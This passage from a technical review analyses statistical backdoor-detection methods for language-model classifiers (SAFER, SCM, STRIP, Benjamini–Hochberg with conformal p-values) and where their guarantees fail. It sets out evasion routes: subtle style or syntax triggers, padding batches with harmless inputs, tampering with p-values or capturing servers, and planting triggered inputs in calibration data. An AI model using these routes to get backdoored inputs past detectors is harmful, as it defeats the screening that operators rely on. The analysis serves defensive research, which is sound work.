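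A higher λ reduces the bias if attacks become rarer towards the clean end of the range, but it cannot remove the bias entirely. *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010) shows that for a fixed λ the estimate does not converge to the true share even under purity, the condition that attacks become vanishingly rare at the cleanest scores. SAFER's assumption is stronger than purity because it excludes attacks from the whole cleanest-looking tenth. Raising λ also leaves fewer inputs to count, so with λ = 0.99 the estimate for a batch of 3,000 inputs would depend on about 24 clean ones.

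### Testing the assumption

Hu and colleagues measured how often backdoored inputs ranked among the cleanest-looking tenth. They tested all 72 combinations of three language models, three data sets, four trigger types and two scores. In 60 of them, the share rounded to 0.000. Of the other twelve, eleven involved the writing-style trigger and one involved the syntactic trigger. The highest share was 6.4%, for the writing-style trigger on Pythia-1B with the activation score. The other shares were at most 0.7%.

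These results support the assumption for rare words and inserted sentences, which a defender is likely to foresee anyway. The violations come from subtler triggers, and the largest violation is above the 5% at which SAFER should accept everything. In that experiment the formula gives an estimated clean share of about 93%, but SAFER accepted only 70% of clean inputs and had an FAR of 0.114. Errors in the density estimates probably made the rule stricter than it should have been, and a defender can't count on such errors to help.

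Even a small violation matters when attacks are common. For the style trigger on Yelp reviews with BERT and the activation score, only 0.4% of attacks ranked in the cleanest-looking tenth. If 60% of inputs are attacks, the bias is 0.6 × 0.004/0.1, or 2.4 percentage points, and the predicted true FAR is about 0.15. Hu and colleagues found 0.14 in that experiment, although they write that SAFER stayed below its 0.1 target throughout this series of tests.

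Hu and colleagues also simulated violations of the assumption with normally distributed scores. When the attacks' mean score was one standard deviation from the clean mean, 1.1% of attacks broke the assumption and the FAR was 0.116. At half a standard deviation, 3.7% broke it and the FAR was 0.166. They do not state what share of the simulated inputs were attacks, but if it was a fifth, these results are close to the 12.5% and 17.7% in the table above. They conclude that SAFER is reliable as long as the two distributions are sufficiently separated. That is a fair reading, but a defender who has never seen the attack cannot check the separation.

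*BadActs* (2024), which introduced the activation score, tested attacks trained to pull the activations of backdoored inputs towards the clean range. Its defence, which repairs suspicious activations, became only moderately worse. The overall distance from the clean range fell substantially, but certain neurons stayed far from their normal range. SAFER's score, however, is the share of all activations more than three standard deviations from their clean mean. If an attack pushes 50 of 10,000 activations out of range, the score changes by only half a percentage point, so a signal that is clear in those neurons may be faint in the score.

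### Random errors in the clean share

Even if the assumption holds perfectly, the estimated clean share varies from batch to batch because it depends on a few hundred inputs. With 1,500 clean calibration inputs, a batch of 3,000 and a true clean share of 80%, the estimate's standard deviation is about 8 percentage points. The calibration set contributes slightly more to this variation than the batch.

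Errors of that size have large effects. The following results are for a score that perfectly separates attacks from clean inputs, with exact densities, 20% attacks and a target of 10%.

| Estimated clean share | Clean inputs accepted | Attacks accepted | True FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 72% | none | none | 0% |
| 75% | all | 17% | 4% |
| 80% (correct) | all | 44% | 10% |
| 85% | all | 72% | 15% |
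| 90% or more | all | all | 20% |

If the estimate is below 72%, every clean input appears to have an attack probability above 10%, so SAFER accepts nothing. This would happen in roughly one batch in six. In about one batch in ten, the estimate would be at least 90% and SAFER would accept every attack.

Attacks get through in the last two rows because the estimated probability of being clean can exceed 100%. At an estimated clean share of 85%, it is 0.85/0.8, or 106%, for each clean input. The published algorithm does not cap it at 100%, so each accepted clean input has a slightly negative estimated probability of being an attack, and these negative values let the rule accept some attacks. With a cap, both rows would be the same as the row for 80%.

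Hu and colleagues' simulations suggest that the estimate also varies in practice. Even when the attacks' mean was four standard deviations from the clean mean and no attack violated the assumption, SAFER accepted 87% of clean inputs on average, with a spread of 23 percentage points between runs. With scores this well separated, a simple threshold would accept nearly all clean inputs and reject nearly all attacks.

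Hu and colleagues varied the sizes of the calibration set and the batch between 500 and 2,000 inputs on the AG News data. The average FAR was above the target of 0.1 in eight of 18 settings, with a maximum of 0.118. With the Mahalanobis score and 500 inputs in each set, the average was 0.102 with a spread of 0.058, so the FAR in individual batches must often have been well above the target. They describe this as effective control with small samples, which is accurate for the average but not for a defender who has a single batch.

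### Results on three language models

The main experiments used three text-classification tasks, which were classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews, classifying AG News articles by topic and detecting toxic language in the HSOL data. The victim models were BERT, RoBERTa and Pythia-1B. All three are small by current standards, and the experiments don't cover models that write open-ended text. Hu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data and backdoored 20% of the test inputs. They set the target FAR at 0.1 and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

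SAFER usually met this target or came close to it. With two scores, each model has 24 results, and the FAR was above 0.1 in four of them for BERT, nine for RoBERTa and three for Pythia-1B. The highest value was 0.117. One would expect these small excesses from a method that accepts as many inputs as its target allows and has only an asymptotic guarantee.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues ran SCM, Xian and colleagues' method for bounding the false positive rate, with the same two scores. Its FAR was above 0.1 in 55 of 72 results and was often around 0.2. In these experiments, a detector that accepts every input has a FAR of 0.20. One that accepts all attacks but only 95.2% of clean inputs has a FAR of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.952), or 0.208. For the rare-word trigger on AG News with BERT, SCM accepted 95.2% of clean inputs and had a FAR of 0.208, so it caught practically none of those attacks.

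In general, a reported FAR converts to a miss rate as follows:

miss rate = FAR/(1 − FAR) × (share of clean inputs accepted) × *C*/(1 − *C*).

The last factor is 4 here. The next table applies the formula to some of the published averages, so its figures are approximate.

| Model and data | Trigger | Score | SCM: clean accepted | SCM: attacks accepted | SAFER: clean accepted | SAFER: attacks accepted |
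|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | rare word | Mahalanobis | 95% | 100% | 88% | 30% |
| BERT, HSOL | style | Mahalanobis | 95% | 93% | 56% | 27% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | sentence | activation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 48% |
| RoBERTa, HSOL | rare word | activation | 100% | 11% | 100% | 43% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | syntax | activation | 100% | 0.4% | 100% | 24% |

The first row shows SAFER's main strength. SAFER stopped about 70% of these attacks, while SCM, using the same kind of score, found none because they did not score higher than the most suspicious clean inputs. The attacks did not rank among the cleanest-looking tenth either, so they were probably concentrated in the middle of the clean range, as in the narrow-band example. A detector with a fixed threshold cannot exploit such a concentration, however well the threshold is calibrated.

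The last two rows show the drawback of allowing errors up to the target. In the syntax experiment, the activation score separated attacks from clean inputs so well that SCM let almost no attacks through. SAFER accepted nearly the same share of clean inputs but let in about a quarter of the attacks, and still met its target with an FAR of 0.056. SCM had the lower FAR in ten of the 72 comparisons. A defender could reject any input that either method rejects, which would prevent the worst failures of both but also reject a few more clean inputs.

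SAFER can also reject many inputs from legitimate users. With the Mahalanobis score and the style trigger on HSOL, it rejected 44% of clean inputs on BERT and 57% on Pythia-1B, and the FAR was still 0.108 in both cases. Hu and colleagues warn that strictly controlling the FAR may increase false rejections for certain groups of users, and they recommend careful calibration and human oversight. They also list balancing FAR control with other performance measures as future work.

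The comparison with STRIP is harder to interpret. STRIP's FAR was between 0.184 and 0.201 in all 36 results. For the rare-word trigger on Yelp with BERT, this means that it rejected about 14% of attacks and 11% of clean inputs, hardly better than rejecting inputs at random. Earlier papers reported much better results. In the original *STRIP* experiments on images, the miss rate at a false positive rate of 1% was zero in four of five tests and 1.85% in the other. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP to text and reported miss rates below 2% for each of ten triggers when STRIP rejected 3% of clean inputs.

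The gap may be due to different models, triggers or ways of perturbing the text. Hu and colleagues ran all the earlier defences with a public toolkit's default settings, which may not suit STRIP on these models. The comparison with SCM is better evidence for SAFER because both methods used the same underlying scores.

### When attacks are rare

The miss rate at an FAR of 0.1 depends strongly on how common attacks are. The figures below assume that the detector accepts every clean input.

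| Share of inputs backdoored | Attacks accepted at an FAR of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 10% | 100% |

When attacks make up less than 10% of inputs, accepting everything meets the target. SAFER looks for the largest batch that meets the target, so it will accept everything if its estimates are correct. In Hu and colleagues' loan-approval example, attacks would presumably be a tiny fraction of applications, so every attack could succeed while the bank met its FAR target.

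A defender can address this by setting a stricter target. Hu and colleagues tested targets down to 0.01 with 20% attacks and report that SAFER met them in most scenarios. At a target of 0.01, a detector that accepts all clean inputs can let in only 4% of attacks, compared with 44% at a target of 0.1. A defender should therefore choose a target well below the share of attacks, but this requires knowing roughly what that share is.

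Stricter targets also require much more accurate estimates. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks and the defender wants to catch about 90% of them, which corresponds to an FAR of 0.1%. If the estimated clean share is 0.1 percentage points too low, even a perfect score cannot meet the target, and SAFER will accept almost nothing. With λ = 0.9, reducing the standard deviation from each source to 0.1 points requires about nine million test inputs and as many clean calibration inputs. A λ of 0.5 would lower each figure to about one million, but the defender would have to assume that no attack ranks in the cleaner-looking half.

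SAFER also needs a batch of inputs before it can decide, because it estimates the overall density and the clean share from that batch. A bank may be able to collect loan applications for a day, but a chatbot has to answer immediately. Its operator could estimate both quantities from yesterday's traffic and apply them to today's requests, but the estimates would then reflect yesterday's attacks. If a new type of trigger appeared overnight and its inputs scored in a range that had been almost entirely clean, SAFER would give them a high probability of being clean and accept them until the next update.

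## When the attacker corrupts scores, p-values or reference data

The guarantees so far hold for any trigger the attacker chooses, but they assume that nobody tampers with the scores, p-values or calibration data. Several studies examine what happens when someone does. The main three cover altered scores, false p-values and contaminated calibration data. They use simulations and ordinary outlier-detection data, such as card transactions and photographs, rather than backdoors. Many of their results still apply to backdoors because conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) work the same way whatever the outliers are. An attacker can also influence BH without tampering, by sending more inputs.

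### Inputs that arrive together

BH decides on a whole batch at once, so each input affects the decisions about the others. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains 100 conspicuous attacks, whose p-values for the hypothesis "clean" are close to zero. At level 0.1, the threshold at rank 100 is 100 × 0.1/1,000, or 0.01, and it applies to every input in the batch. About nine of the 900 clean inputs have p-values that small, and counting them raises the threshold to 0.011. BH then flags about ten clean inputs along with the 100 attacks. The false discovery rate (FDR) is 9%, so the guarantee holds. But in a batch of 1,000 clean inputs, BH would flag only about 0.12 inputs on average. An attacker could therefore cause a service to reject more of its legitimate customers' inputs by sending it conspicuous attacks.

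Sending ordinary inputs has the opposite effect, because a larger batch lowers the threshold at every rank. In an earlier example, ten attacks outscored all 999 calibration inputs, so each had a p-value of 0.001, and BH flagged all ten in a batch of 1,000. If the attacker adds 1,000 ordinary inputs, the threshold at rank 10 falls to 0.0005, which is lower than any p-value this calibration set can produce. BH would then need about twenty inputs with a p-value of 0.001 to flag any, and clean inputs would supply the other ten in only about one batch in fifty.

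An attacker can also defeat a bound on the false acceptance rate (FAR) by adding harmless inputs. With a target of 10% and a perfect score, SAFER accepts 44% of the attacks when a batch of 1,000 contains 200. If the attacker adds 1,000 harmless inputs, attacks make up only 10% of the batch, so SAFER can accept all of them. BH calibrated on representative attack samples limits this damage because it never accepts an input whose p-value exceeds the level, however many harmless inputs are added. A threshold fixed in advance avoids the problem because each decision depends on only one input.

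### Altering a few scores

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) consider an attacker who can change up to *c* of the p-values before BH runs, for example by altering the underlying data. The attacker knows which null hypotheses are true, sees all the p-values and wants to maximize the share of rejections that are wrong. For a detector whose null hypothesis is that an input is clean, these wrong rejections are false alarms.

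They analyse a simple attack that makes *c* clean inputs look suspicious enough for BH to flag them. If the p-values were independent beforehand, the FDR after the attack is

*q* × *m*₀/*m* + the average of *c*/*R*′,

where *R*′ is the number of inputs that BH flags after the change. (The second term counts only batches with at least *c* clean p-values above *q*, which includes nearly all large batches when *c* is small.) The clean inputs that the attacker left alone contribute as much to the FDR as before, and each altered input adds one false flag.

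The damage therefore depends on how much BH would have flagged anyway. If it would have flagged nothing, a single altered input is often the only one flagged, which makes the share of false flags 100%. If the batch contains 100 attacks with p-values very close to zero, ten altered inputs add at most 10/110, or about 9 percentage points, to that share. BH's resistance to tampering depends heavily on the distribution of attack scores, even though its ordinary guarantee holds for any such distribution.

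In their simulations, each batch had 900 true null hypotheses and 100 false ones, and the BH level was 0.1. Scores under the true null hypotheses had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the average FDR after the attack for three values of the mean score under the false ones.

| P-values changed | Mean 0 | Mean 1 | Mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
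| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

The changes can be small. With a mean of 1, the best possible single change raised the FDR to 78% but moved the score by only about half a standard deviation on average. A stricter BH level makes the problem worse, because BH then more often flags nothing.

Chen and colleagues also attacked the method of Bates and colleagues on real card transactions, and its conformal p-values offered no special protection. They trained an isolation forest on about 142,000 genuine transactions, used about as many for calibration, and tested batches of 900 genuine and 100 fraudulent ones. Without tampering, the FDR was 8% to 9%. Changing five p-values raised it to 17%, changing ten to 23%, and changing twenty to 31%.

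Even an FDR of 99% can mean very little extra work. In the simulation with a mean of 0, changing one p-value added only about 1.1 flags per batch. An analyst who reviews one false alarm on an otherwise quiet day loses a few minutes. Twenty changes to the card data raised the number of flags from 58 to 89, which is a more serious burden.

The attacker also needs a way to alter other people's inputs or scores. The attacker's own strange inputs do not break the theorem, because they do not come from the clean distribution and flagging them with BH is correct.

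Most backdoor attackers would rather get their inputs accepted than cause false alarms. If the null hypothesis is "backdoored", wrongly rejecting it means accepting an attack, and the formula gives the increase in the FAR. Suppose the attacker makes ten attacks look clean and BH then accepts 850 inputs. The FAR rises by only 10/850, or 1.2 percentage points, but all ten attacks get through. The increase is small only because BH accepts so many inputs, so it shouldn't reassure a defender who cares about each attack.

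### False p-values from captured servers

A large service might divide its screening among several servers. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Multiple Testing with False Discovery Rate Control*, model a network in which each node computes p-values for its own hypotheses and sends them to a central server, which runs BH on all of them. An attacker captures some of the nodes and sends false p-values from them. The study compares two attacks:

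- **Oracle attack.** The attacker knows which null hypotheses are true. The captured nodes report a p-value of 0 for each true one and 1 for each false one.
- **BH-classifier attack.** The attacker does not know which are true, so each captured node runs BH on its own p-values. It then reports 1 for the hypotheses that BH rejected and 0 for the rest.

If the null hypothesis is that an input is clean, both attacks make most clean inputs at the captured nodes look backdoored. The oracle attack also hides every backdoored input there.

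Zhang and colleagues prove that the oracle attack always increases the FDR. Their formula has the same form as the one for altered scores, with the number of clean inputs at captured nodes in place of *c*. That number can be in the thousands, so the increase can be very large. In their simulations with 10,000 hypotheses, the two attacks' FDRs differed negligibly overall, so an attacker does not need to know which inputs are clean.

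They also simulated power, the share of false null hypotheses that the server rejects, but left a full analysis to future work. A calculation for one network shows that power can be a poor measure of the damage. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, the attacker has captured a fifth of the nodes, and the BH level is 0.05. As in one of their simulations, the tests are two-sided and the attacks' mean scores lie between 2.5 and 3 standard deviations from the clean mean.

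| | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 4% | 48% |
| Oracle attack | 63% | 49% |
| BH-classifier attack | 58% | 60% |

The oracle attack hides all 400 attacks at the captured nodes, but its 1,600 false zeros also loosen the threshold at the honest nodes. The server then detects 61% of attacks there instead of 48%, which makes up for the loss. The BH-classifier attack reports zeros for about half of the real attacks at the captured nodes, which helps the server find them. This also makes the attack's FDR slightly lower in this example.

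The central server can counter the BH-classifier attack if it knows which nodes the attacker has captured and which attack they are using. It replaces every zero from those nodes with a random number between 0 and 1. This restores the FDR bound because p-values of true null hypotheses follow the same distribution, but the server still misses the attacks that the captured nodes reported as 1. A server with that much information could probably do better by rescreening those inputs itself.

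Zhang and colleagues also describe two attacks that leave no conspicuous zeros. In one, each captured node rescales its p-values so that inputs that look clean and those that look like attacks swap ranges. This raised the FDR steeply even when the attacker had captured only a few nodes. In the other, each captured node shuffles its p-values among its inputs, and the FDR rose in proportion to the share of captured nodes.

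An attacker who only wants backdoored inputs accepted can succeed without breaking the FDR bound. In *False Discovery Rate Based Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantines* (2012), captured sensors that send false reports, called Byzantines, report 1 − *p* instead of *p*. For a true null hypothesis, 1 − *p* has the same uniform distribution as *p*, so BH still controls the FDR. But an attack with a p-value of 0.001 is now reported as 0.999, and the number of detections falls. This is the more worrying case for backdoor screening, because a defender who checks only the share of false alarms would find nothing wrong.

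### Attacks in the clean calibration set

Calibration data collected from ordinary traffic may include some attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually makes the test too cautious rather than invalid. Attacks with high scores push new inputs down the ranking, which raises their conformal p-values, so the detector flags fewer of them.

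For a test at level α with *n*₀ clean calibration inputs and *n*₁ attacks among them, they prove that the false positive rate (FPR) is at most

α − *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1) × (1 − α − *F*).

Here *F* is the average share of the stray attacks that score at or below the test's cut-off. Suppose the calibration set has 990 clean inputs and ten attacks, all of which score above the cut-off. At a level of 2%, the bound is about 1%, because about twenty calibration inputs score above the cut-off and ten of them are attacks, which leaves only about ten clean inputs.

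The bound exceeds α if *F* is greater than 1 − α, which can happen when the contaminating inputs score lower than clean ones. An attacker could try to cause this by planting inputs that look more ordinary than the clean ones. Even if all the planted inputs score below the cut-off, the bound rises only to α × (1 + *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)). With 3% contamination, a 2% test would have an FPR of at most about 2.06%. To double the FPR, the attacker would have to plant about as many inputs as there are clean ones.

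Planting high-scoring inputs does far more damage. In the earlier example, ten attacks outscore 999 clean calibration inputs. If ten of those 999 are instead planted inputs that score even higher, the p-value of each attack rises from 0.001 to 0.011. In a batch of 1,000 at level 0.1, BH can flag inputs with that p-value only if it flags at least 110 inputs in total. A larger calibration set does not help if the same share of it is planted. Bashari and colleagues call this behaviour conservative, which is accurate for false alarms, but an attacker who gets a few triggered inputs into the calibration set can make later attacks with the same trigger very hard to detect.

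Deleting all the highest-scoring calibration inputs removes clean inputs along with outliers. The remaining clean inputs then look more ordinary than real traffic, and false alarms increase. Bashari and colleagues instead propose Label-Trim, in which people examine only the highest-scoring calibration inputs, 50 in most of their experiments, and remove only the outliers. Labelling a few inputs this way can help a lot because the highest calibration scores determine the small p-values.

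They tested the method on photographs from CIFAR-10, with outliers from six other image collections. The calibration set had 3,000 images and the target false-positive rate was 1%. The next table shows averages over the six collections, with detections given relative to those of the ordinary test on the contaminated set.

| Outliers in calibration set | FPR, ordinary test | FPR, Label-Trim | Detections, Label-Trim | Detections, perfectly clean set |
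|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.52 times | 1.55 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.79 times | 1.96 times |

With 5% contamination, 150 of the 3,000 images were outliers, so 50 labels could remove at most a third of them. Label-Trim still recovered most of the lost detections. When the outliers were pictures of textures, it raised the share detected from 12% to 21%, compared with 22% for a clean set. Deleting the top 5% of scores without checking them raised the average FPR to 3.6%. Labelling 50 random images and calibrating on the clean ones detected nothing, because 50 calibration images cannot produce a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

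The theorem for Label-Trim guarantees an FPR close to the target or below it if the number of labels is at most α(*n* + 1), where *n* is the size of the calibration set. The limit here is only 30 labels, but the FPR stayed near 1% or below with 50. Bashari and colleagues attribute this partly to nobody having chosen their outliers to deceive the detector, so a defender should not count on a similarly low FPR against an attacker. The theory covers only the FPR of a single test, not the FDR of a batch.

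To apply Label-Trim to backdoors, people must be able to recognise a backdoored input. They could easily spot a yellow square, but a sentence in a Biblical style looks harmless. For such triggers, they would have to check whether the model's answer is wrong, and a wrong answer does not prove that a trigger caused it. Label-Trim also examines only high-scoring inputs, so it would miss planted inputs with ordinary scores, though these do less harm.

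Contamination can build up if a detector keeps adding new inputs to its reference data. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors that used their reference bank to decide what to add made more mistakes as the bank became less pure, until over 90% of its contents did not belong there. The paper's remedy is to test each candidate against a fixed reserve that new inputs cannot enter. With this change, the share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1%, and the bound on the FPR held. Even so, updating the reference data did not improve detection in these experiments compared with leaving it fixed.
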